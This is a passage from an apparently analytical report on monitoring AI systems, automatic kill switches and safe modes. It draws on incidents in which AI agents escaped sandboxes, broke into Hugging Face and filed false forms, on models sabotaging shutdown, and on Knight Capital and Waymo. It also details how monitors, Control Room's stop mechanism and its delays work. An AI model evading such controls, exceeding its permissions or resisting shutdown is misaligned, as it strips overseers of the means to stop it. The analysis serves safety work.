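Anthropic found most of the cases through a review of transcripts that had been under way since July. The review started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access and only later covered tests that were meant to have it. The government's statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, dates the discovery to late September. By then the May application had gone unnoticed for nearly four months or longer, and the tip for about ten weeks. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and the White House responded by demanding immediate disclosure from all AI companies. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but most of it came before the discovery, so a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have shortened only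 the last week or two.

The classifier that Anthropic described in August would probably not have helped, because it monitors for escapes and unexpected internet access. These models were allowed online, and filling in forms was part of their work. A fixed rule against submitting forms on government websites would have stopped both the tip and the visa applications, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

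Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these." It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported, and has extended the review to lower-risk transcripts and to its staff's own use of Claude. It also thinks clearer task instructions might have prevented some of the failures. Turning off the internet is the most reliable of these measures, but Park notes that web search is hard to test realistically offline, and that Anthropic runs many tasks hundreds or thousands of times partly to catch rare behaviour. Customers' agents still work on the live web, often with instructions at least as vague as those in the evaluations.

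### Who holds which part of the evidence

The police had the false tip in their records for 81 days. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and nothing about it suggested an AI company. Anthropic had the transcript, which showed what the model had done, but nobody there had read it. Either side could have uncovered the failure, though the police would have needed Anthropic's help to learn where the tip came from. In one of the link-shortening cases, the operator of the service da.gd noticed the behaviour and reported it to Anthropic, which had already found it internally.

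In that test Anthropic was both provider and deployer, so it held the whole record of what its model did. Usually the record is divided. A provider knows how its model works but may never see how a hospital uses it. The hospital sees only its own nurses' corrections. The patient who waits five hours may not know that software ranked the queue. Sidhu and colleagues add cloud companies and the developers of other applications to the list, and conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm.

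Combining weak signals can make a failure obvious. Suppose nurses in each of the triage company's 40 hospitals normally correct the ranking once an hour on average. In the week when a dozen hospitals change their forms, the rate in those hospitals rises to three. A single hospital would have little reason to suspect a failure after three corrections in an hour, because chance produces that many about one hour in twelve. But across all 40 hospitals, the hourly total rises from about 40 to 64, nearly four standard deviations above normal. The company could spot this within an hour if the hospitals sent it their counts, which need not include patients' names.

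The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which is a reasonable legal basis for such an arrangement. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider could probably comply by analysing each hospital's data separately.

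Public databases combine reports across companies, but they record only a fraction of the harm and favour dramatic events covered in English. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that estimate probably comes from three entries that each describe many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Without that statement, the estimated rise would have been much smaller. Driverless cars are easier to track because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, which researchers can divide by the miles driven.

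## How does an automatic block stop a failing system?

An alert does not stop a failing system by itself. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

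An automatic block needs four parts. The trip condition is the measurement that triggers it. The *decision rule* determines whether software stops the system at once or a person gets time to look first. The *actuator* stops the system, for example by cancelling a login or refusing a command. The *reset rule* determines who may restart the system and on what evidence. For the hospital's appointments agent, the trip condition might be an eleventh cancellation in one request. The decision rule might be to stop the agent at once, because a letter to a patient is hard to take back. The booking system could act as the actuator by refusing further cancellations from the agent, and the reset rule might require a clinic manager to approve the list before the agent restarts.

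In the September failure, the trip condition worked but the automatic stop did not, so staff had to step in. OpenAI had given them a decision rule a month earlier. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, and the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is sensible because an inconclusive investigation ends in a pause. If the September alert was this kind of alert, however, the pause came about two hours late.

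### From one command to a whole fleet

The same alarm can justify a very small stop or a very large one. For the appointments agent, the levels would look like this.

| Level | What the block stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A single cancellation command | The rest of the agent's work |
| One tool or permission | All cancellations by the agent | Bookings and reminders |
| One session | Everything the agent is doing for one receptionist | Its work for other staff |
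| One customer | The agent throughout the hospital | The same agent in other hospitals |
| Whole fleet | The agent in every hospital | The provider's other products |
| Training run | Work on the next version | The versions already in use |

The right level for a block depends on where the fault is. If the agent saved a misleading note during one session, stopping that session may be enough. If the fault is in the model, every hospital using that model has it. Usually nobody knows which it is when the alarm sounds, so a provider might reasonably start with a narrow block and widen it if alarms follow elsewhere. The exception is an agent that is breaking into someone else's computers, because a second alarm may come too late to prevent the damage.

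OpenAI moved from wide blocks to narrower ones in the summer of 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the whole model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause a single session.

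The same month, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing its frontier models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. In August, a significant number of workloads had still not resumed. A wide block is quick to apply because nobody has to work out which runs are dangerous first, but someone has to do that before the block can be lifted.

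### Who may switch it back on?

OpenAI's session monitor pauses the work and alerts the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the model can continue. This takes few resources, and the user probably knows best what the model was supposed to be doing. But the user also wants the task finished, and since most alarms from a monitor of rare events are false, users may soon click "continue" out of habit.

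Wider blocks need oversight from someone with less at stake in the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September failure, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning* (training by reward). Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The rule would be much weaker if only the managers who wanted the run to continue judged the documents. After the September failure, OpenAI decided against a reset and said that it would not resume training that model.

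If software restarts a blocked system after a fixed wait, the fault is still there and the system can fail again. Suppose a faulty agent does damage for one minute before the block stops it, and software restarts it ten minutes later. Each cycle takes 11 minutes, so the agent fails about 44 times in an eight-hour night.

A restart can also do damage after the original fault has gone. OpenAI reported that an outage on 4 March 2026 started this way. A *circuit breaker*, a program that pauses an operation to protect the rest of a system, had paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service together. Users had about 30 minutes of errors and delays.

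The appointments agent could fail in the same way. If a block stops it from nine until eleven, receptionists will fill some of the free slots by hand while requests to the agent pile up. If the agent then worked through the whole queue, it could give patients slots that were no longer free. Someone should check or discard the queue first, then let a few requests through before releasing the rest. OpenAI is adding a similar safeguard to prevent large batches from running after a long pause.

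Automatic restart is reasonable when the cause of the stop is outside the AI system and software can check whether that cause is gone. If the agent stopped because the booking system was down, a program can send the booking system a test query every minute and restart the agent when it gets a response. No such test exists for a model that has begun to get around its restrictions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

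Financial regulators have required blocks on automated systems for longer than AI legislators have. The US *market access rule*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 and which took effect in 2011, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The law firm WilmerHale explains that these brokers must have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. In 2012, an automated system failed at Knight Capital, a large American broker that had mostly not put its controls into practice.

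Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to the exchanges. In the summer of 2012 the firm updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked. The old code on that server contained an unused function, which orders for the new programme switched on. The function had once stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but Knight had since moved that feature to another part of the program. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, the firm never retested the code after the move. The server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

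The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that an internal system sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened on 1 August. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

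It took Knight 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own. Finance Magnates (2013) put the loss at $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, which nearly bankrupted the firm.

The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed it in about a second, so a block triggered by the limit might have ended the episode almost immediately.

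In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the agency's first case under the market access rule. According to the SEC (2013), the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had failed to review properly whether its controls worked. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, reports that the SEC also censured the firm, ordered it to stop such violations and required it to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's incentive to install a better block.

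### What the EU requires of trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is more specific than the American rule. It requires checks before a firm submits an order, alerts while it trades, and further controls afterwards. Its best-known provision, the *kill functionality* in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires that in an emergency a firm be able to cancel its waiting orders immediately, from a single order on one market to every outstanding order on all markets. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm could cancel everything but could not stop one faulty algorithm while leaving the others running.

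ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether a firm must have a single button that cancels all orders in all kinds of assets, for both itself and its clients. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) restates the requirement that the firm be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately, and calls an effective kill function essential to risk management.

The kill function would not have been enough to save Knight, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and many of Knight's had already gone through while new ones kept coming. Another provision of the same regulation fits that failure much better and covers all four parts of a block. It requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the trading system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

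The EU rules also require companies other than the trading firm to be able to stop its orders. A broker that lets clients trade directly under its name must be able to block or cancel certain orders from them automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires the exchange to have a kill function too. The exchange can cancel a member's orders when the member asks because its own systems have failed, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to repair the system that was causing the damage. Under the EU rules, a firm in that position can now ask the exchange to cancel its orders.

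### The stop button in the AI Act

The AI Act's counterpart to the kill function is Article 14(4)(e), which requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the hospital's staff halt the triage tool in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some room to argue about what a particular system needs.

This requirement is looser than the trading rules. The trading firm has to be able to cancel orders "immediately", while Article 14 sets no time limit. Article 14 also covers only a stop by a person, so it depends on somebody noticing the failure. It doesn't define a safe state either. For the triage tool, this might be a list of patients in order of arrival, but the safe state is much less obvious for an agent that has cancelled half of a clinic's appointments.

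The stop button also halts only one hospital's copy of the triage tool, because it belongs to the deployer's staff. The other 39 hospitals carry on with the same fault. A company that wanted to stop all forty at once would need its own block, which Article 14 doesn't require. Some flexibility is understandable in a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control, but the legislators could have required providers to state how long a stop takes and to test the stop.

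### OpenAI's Control Room

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the September failure happened at that stage. OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping that work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

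凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raise an alarm or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from a *cache*, a temporary store of recent permissions, which can briefly let a stopped job continue. OpenAI is trying to make the stop instantaneous.

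The model's output is a good place for the actuator to act. An agent can do nothing new without fresh output, so blocking it works whatever the agent is doing and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But if the agent has already started an ordinary program on another computer, that program doesn't need the model and may keep running. To stop it, someone would also have to cut the network connection or cancel the credentials that the program uses.

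OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, presents automatic blocking as one layer among several. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This automatic stop failed to happen in September.

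Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person, but a large group of agents can do a lot in it. If 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 7,000 more actions in 35 seconds. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other delays in this section.

| Delay | Length | Further actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's longest delay after a stop order | 35 seconds | 7,000 |
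| First query to alert, September 2026 | 12 minutes | 144,000 |
| Time allowed to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 360,000 |
| Alert to manual stop, September 2026 | 2.5 hours | 1.8 million |

Replacing a manual stop with an automatic one removes most of the delay. After that, shortening the 35 seconds helps little unless the alert also comes sooner. If a monitor still takes 12 minutes to raise the alarm, an instant stop would reduce the total only from 151,000 actions to 144,000.

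Most of the 7,000 actions may be harmless, such as reading a file. For the dangerous ones, a provider can make the agent wait for a monitor's approval, so that it can't exploit the monitor's delay. This slows the agent down and uses computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring already used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Limiting how fast agents can act takes less computing power. If each agent could send only one message a minute to an outside system, the 1,000 agents could send no more than about 1,000 messages in 35 seconds.

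### Asking the model to accept a stop

Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct that requires its AI models to accept shutdown. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must let a task fail if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027.

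Such a rule would be useful if training made models follow it, especially the part about letting a task fail, because many of the failures in Anthropic's October disclosure came from models that worked around an obstacle. But it can't replace a block, because in some experiments AI models have sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The actuator therefore needs to be where the model can't change it, as it is in Control Room.

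### False stops and deliberate ones

Every block will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. Clients of trading firms worried about this soon after the Knight case. Masso (2013), in *Don’t be killed by your brokers’ market access kill switches*, warned investors to find out what could cause their broker to lock them out of the market and what would then happen to their orders and positions. Masso ran a company in the industry and may have had something to sell, but the concern is reasonable. An investor who buys one share and plans to sell another to balance the risk could be locked out before the sale and left exposed to that risk.

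Designers usually limit the effect of a false stop and make it easy to reverse, and they require a person to approve a block on a whole fleet if there is time.

Attackers can also set off a block on purpose. Suppose someone emails the hospital an appointment request that contains instructions for breaking into its database. The agent reads the email, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the rule is to block the customer, that one email shuts the agent down throughout the hospital. The attacker gains much less if the block covers only the session that read the email, or if a wider block requires alarms from several unrelated sources. Keeping the exact conditions that trigger a block secret helps a little, although a patient attacker could find them by trial and error.

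Control Room is more exposed to this problem than most blocks. It is *fail-closed*, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. A fault or a successful attack could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Letting jobs continue whenever Control Room failed would be worse, because an agent or an intruder would then have a reason to disable it. Research can usually wait a few hours, but a hospital that relied on a fail-closed block would need a fallback.

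Stopping one system can unintentionally stop others. In July 2025 OpenAI released faulty code to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work. As OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* explains, the same group also managed some of the models that customers were using. Error rates rose for about 20 minutes on one model and about 35 minutes in ChatGPT's search function. This was an ordinary software fault, but deliberately stopping those computers could have had much the same effect. An operator can reduce the risk by listing what depends on each system and separating the critical services. Such lists go out of date quickly, and the surest way to find omissions is to stop the system in a drill.

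### Copies beyond the operator's reach

Control Room can refuse a request because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. With open weights, the developer has no central point at which to refuse requests. The developer could include a stop function in the software that comes with the weights, but a user could delete it. The same is true of stolen weights.

Other people can still stop individual copies of an open model. A hospital can switch off its own server, a cloud company can close a customer's account, and a booking system can reject an agent's login whichever model the agent uses. These measures work well against a fault in one deployment but badly against a dangerous ability that every copy shares, because thousands of people would have to act, including some who want the ability. A fleet-wide block is impossible after release, so the developer has to consider it beforehand.

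The problem is milder for closed models. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that engineers have built to keep working if any one part fails. The developer may not control all of them. This makes a stop slower and harder to organise, but still possible, since the developer can require every data centre to check a central list of permissions, much as Control Room does for research. Whether the data centres would comply in an emergency depends partly on their contracts, which the developer should settle in advance.

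### Testing the switch

Neither Knight nor OpenAI knew that its automatic block didn't work until the firm needed it. Blocks are unusually prone to this because a broken one looks exactly like a working one until an emergency, whereas a receptionist complains within minutes if a booking function breaks. Software also changes constantly, and a change to another part of the program can disable the block without anyone noticing, as happened when Knight moved its counter.

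Regular tests greatly reduce this risk. Suppose unrelated changes silently break a block once every four years on average, and engineers repair it whenever it fails a test. With yearly tests, the chance that the block is broken at a random moment is roughly half of one quarter, or about 12%. Monthly tests reduce that to about 1%. Without any tests, the chance that the block is broken after five years is 1 − e^(−5/4), or about 71%.

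A useful test covers every step from detecting the failure to restarting the system. Engineers could plant a harmless imitation of the failure in a small part of the live system, measure the time until the last action stops, and then practise the restart, including the queue. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's training run failed to stop. Testing only the button would have missed that failure if the fault lay in the link between the alarm and the stop. According to Stan, an order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed two days earlier requires officials to promote a kill switch for frontier models and to test it at regular intervals.

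## What is a safe mode, and when is stopping more dangerous than carrying on?

When an automatic block stops an emergency department's triage tool, nurses can rank arriving patients on paper, so the block does fairly little damage. But a ventilator that switched itself off whenever it detected a fault could kill the patient who depended on it.

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it responds to a fault by going into a harmless state, which usually means stopping. An office assistant that drafts emails can simply show an error message as its safe mode, because nobody gets hurt if the drafts stop coming. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while, because stopping is dangerous. Aircraft flight controls are the classic example. Their safe mode has to keep the aircraft flying, so they have several computers, and the rest can carry on when one fails.

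The right response can also depend on the circumstances. A train can normally stop wherever it is, but a burning train should leave the tunnel first. The triage tool is fail-safe only while the hospital has nurses who can rank patients without it. If the hospital cuts those posts because the tool works well, stopping the tool becomes dangerous even though the software hasn't changed.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

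Engineers' standard design for a system that can't just stop is *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In normal conditions, a complex controller runs the system because it performs better than a simple one, although nobody can prove that it is always safe. A switch monitors the system and, when necessary, gives control to a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example, because it backs up the control software written for that aircraft with a second controller based on the older 747.

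The hard part is deciding when to switch. The simple controller can rescue the system only from certain states, called its *recovery region*. By the time something has clearly gone wrong, the system may already have left that region. The switch must therefore happen early enough that nothing the complex controller does before the next check could take the system outside it.

Suppose a car is travelling at its top permitted speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake in a straight line at 4 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

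36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

If the switch checks the road ten times a second, the car covers another 3.6 metres between checks, so the switch must hand over to the simple controller while the car still has about 167 metres of clear road ahead. If it waited until 160 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 km/h even if the simple controller braked correctly.

Simplex is attractive for AI because its safety argument depends on the simple controller, the switch and the sensors, not on the complex controller, which could be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Relying on those parts is also the main weakness of Simplex. If a dirty camera prevents the switch and both controllers from detecting a stopped lorry, the car will hit the lorry. Engineers must also be able to calculate the recovery region, which is easy for a braking car but much harder for most other things that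 AI systems do.

### Weighing the risk against the cost of falling back

A system that falls back at the slightest doubt is not much use, and sometimes it is dangerous. Let p be the chance that the system will fail if it carries on, H the harm that the failure would do, and S the cost of the fallback. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × H, while falling back costs S for certain. If falling back removes the risk, the system should fall back when

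p × H > S

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and experience suggests that one in 100 of these alarms is real, so p is 1%. In an office, the failure might be an assistant sending a confidential contract to the wrong client, which would cost €50,000. The fallback, saving all emails as drafts for the afternoon, costs €50 in staff time. In the hospital, assume for comparison that a triage failure would also cost €50,000. Switching to paper on a busy night requires extra nurses and delays treatment, which costs €5,000.

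| | Cost of fallback (S) | Expected harm (p × H) | Fall back if p is above | Decision at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | €50 | €500 | 0.1% | Fall back |
| Hospital triage tool | €5,000 | €500 | 10% | Carry on |

The office should fall back even though the alarm is almost certainly false, while the hospital should carry on at least until somebody has checked the alarm. The result depends on H, though. If a misranked patient could suffer harm worth €1 million, the hospital's threshold drops to 0.5% and it should fall back too.

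The hospital can also change the answer by preparing. If the software prints a patient list every ten minutes and the nurses have practised working from it, S might fall to €400. With H back at €50,000, the hospital should fall back at 1%. A cheap, well-rehearsed fallback is therefore worth having partly because the hospital can use it on weak evidence.

Falling back rarely removes all the risk, since nurses working on paper make mistakes too. If r is the chance of an equally bad failure in safe mode, the condition becomes (p − r) × H > S. With r at 0.6%, falling back prevents only €200 of expected harm, so even the €400 fallback isn't worth it.

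Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but a hospital can estimate its threshold, S ÷ H, in advance. Staff then only have to judge whether the chance of failure is above or below it. S needs particularly careful estimation because it can rise steeply when many systems fall back at once.

### Ten seconds, then the brakes

Cars have the most developed rules on safe modes. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies only on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the automated system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill.

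- **At the start:** the system asks the driver to take over and suspends films or anything else on the built-in screens that isn't driving.
- **Within 4 seconds:** the warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, includes one the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** the manoeuvre begins. The hazard lights come on and the car slows down, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².
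- **At standstill:** the system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

The car is thus fail-operational for at least ten seconds and fail-safe after that. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, more than half a kilometre in total. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the system may brake harder without waiting.

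The regulation applies the same logic as a Simplex switch to events that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The system must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car would stop before the event even if the driver never responded. The regulation lists roadworks and police vehicles among the events that the system may not know about in advance. It must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects one of these, however little road is left.

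The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or, failing those, its own lane. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, presumably because a car stopped in a fast lane is a serious hazard. Pulling over can also do harm, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi moved towards the kerb with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

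### San Francisco without traffic lights

A robotaxi has no driver to ask, but Waymo's cars can contact remote staff. During a power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025, too many of them did so at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of a power cut in San Francisco, reports that nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. They can do this without human help, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but occasionally a car asks a person to confirm its choice. During the power cut, these requests surged and a backlog built up. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion on already jammed streets.

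Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. By the p × H > S rule they were sensible at the time, because a wrong move at a dark junction could injure someone, while waiting a few seconds does almost no harm. The larger power cut made each wait far more harmful, though it may not have made each crossing much riskier.

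If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, for example, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes. The real situation was probably worse, because a car stuck in a junction blocks others, which may then need help themselves.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars in the right order. That is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. Smith also speculated that the power cut might have taken down the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account doesn't mention or rule out either possibility. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut did knock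 out mobile networks, so both a backlog and lost connections may have played a part.

Waymo eventually paused the service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. This second safe mode was much better than the first, because a parked car doesn't block a junction. But the cars needed an instruction to use it, and a car that has lost its connection can't receive one.

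Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This deals with the backlog by reducing the number of requests for help. None of the steps it listed covers what a car should do when it asks for help and gets no answer. That would matter most after an earthquake or during a wildfire, when emergency vehicles need the roads. Fortune (2025) quoted a statement making this argument by Shane Gusman of the Teamsters. The union has an interest in the matter, since it represents truck drivers and opposes wider approval of driverless vehicles, but the argument is sound.

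Smith partly blames how the industry defines a safe stop. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation by level. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over, whereas a level 4 system must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, by itself. Smith has argued for four years that this condition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably class it as level 3, whatever the company calls it. This seems right, because without a minimum standard almost any stop counts as a success.

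### New UN rules for cars with nobody at the wheel

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions with largely the same content. One is a global technical regulation that each country has to write into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country may adopt all or part of the regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't adopt it.

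The other version, UN Regulation 185, would let a manufacturer get approval in one participating country and have the others recognise it. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July, which gives them until the end of January 2027.

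The rules distinguish systems that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request, from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that if a fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*. This term replaces "minimal risk condition" and is more accurate, since a stopped car still poses some risk.

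The new rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described them as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This is reasonable for cars that must handle whole cities, because no test track could cover everything they will meet. But it leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgement of what counts as a safe place to stop.

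SAE raised this problem in April 2026, while the text was still a draft. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the objection, a manufacturer would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the text didn't define an unsafe place. The manufacturer might therefore never report a robotaxi that made a controlled stop in the middle of a junction.

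Governments were still discussing the details in the autumn. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September on open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including its definition and what a company must do after a car reaches it. Another British paper, from October, suggests new requirements for what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't come. These requirements would apply to the San Francisco failure, but countries haven't agreed to them. Both papers belong to a second phase of work planned for 2026 to 2028.

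### Cars that should have stopped

In November 2026, by contrast, Waymo cars kept driving when they should have stopped. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Waymo said that nobody was injured in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing, which makes these near misses.

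California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them starting 11 November. It was most concerned that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, where people work on foot. The department found the hazard despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

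A better stopping manoeuvre would not have helped here unless something had triggered it. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't trigger a fallback, because its measurements all appear normal. Simplex has the same limitation, since its switch can act only on what the sensors and software detect. One remedy is to give the switch a separate source of information, such as a live map of road closures, although roadworks crews don't always keep such maps up to date.

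Stopping is not always the safest response on a freeway. A car may cause a crash if it stops in a lane where others are doing 100 km/h, but it may hit a worker if it carries on into a closure. It is usually better to slow down early and leave the road, which requires the car to notice the closure from a distance. Braking to a stop from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 96 metres, and more if the car must also change lanes.

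The ban works as a safe mode for the whole fleet. Associated Press reports that Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets in California, and that the company has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026. This fallback causes little disruption, because most passengers can still reach their destination, only more slowly. By the p × H > S rule, even a small chance of killing a roadworker justifies it. The state will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

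### What could an agent fall back to?

Stopping an AI agent can also be dangerous, though usually for a different reason: it can leave a task half done. Suppose the hospital's appointments agent is moving a clinic from Tuesday to Thursday and a monitor stops it halfway. Thirty patients have new appointments, and another thirty have lost their old ones without getting replacements. The agent is harmless now, but the booking system won't be in a safe state until someone finishes the job or undoes it.

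Developers have several candidates for a safe mode that does more than stop.

| Safe mode | What the appointments agent could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Look up appointments and answer questions | Reading can still leak private data |
| Human approval | Prepare changes for a receptionist to confirm | People approve out of habit, or fall behind |
| A simpler model | Handle routine bookings | It may share the first model's fault |
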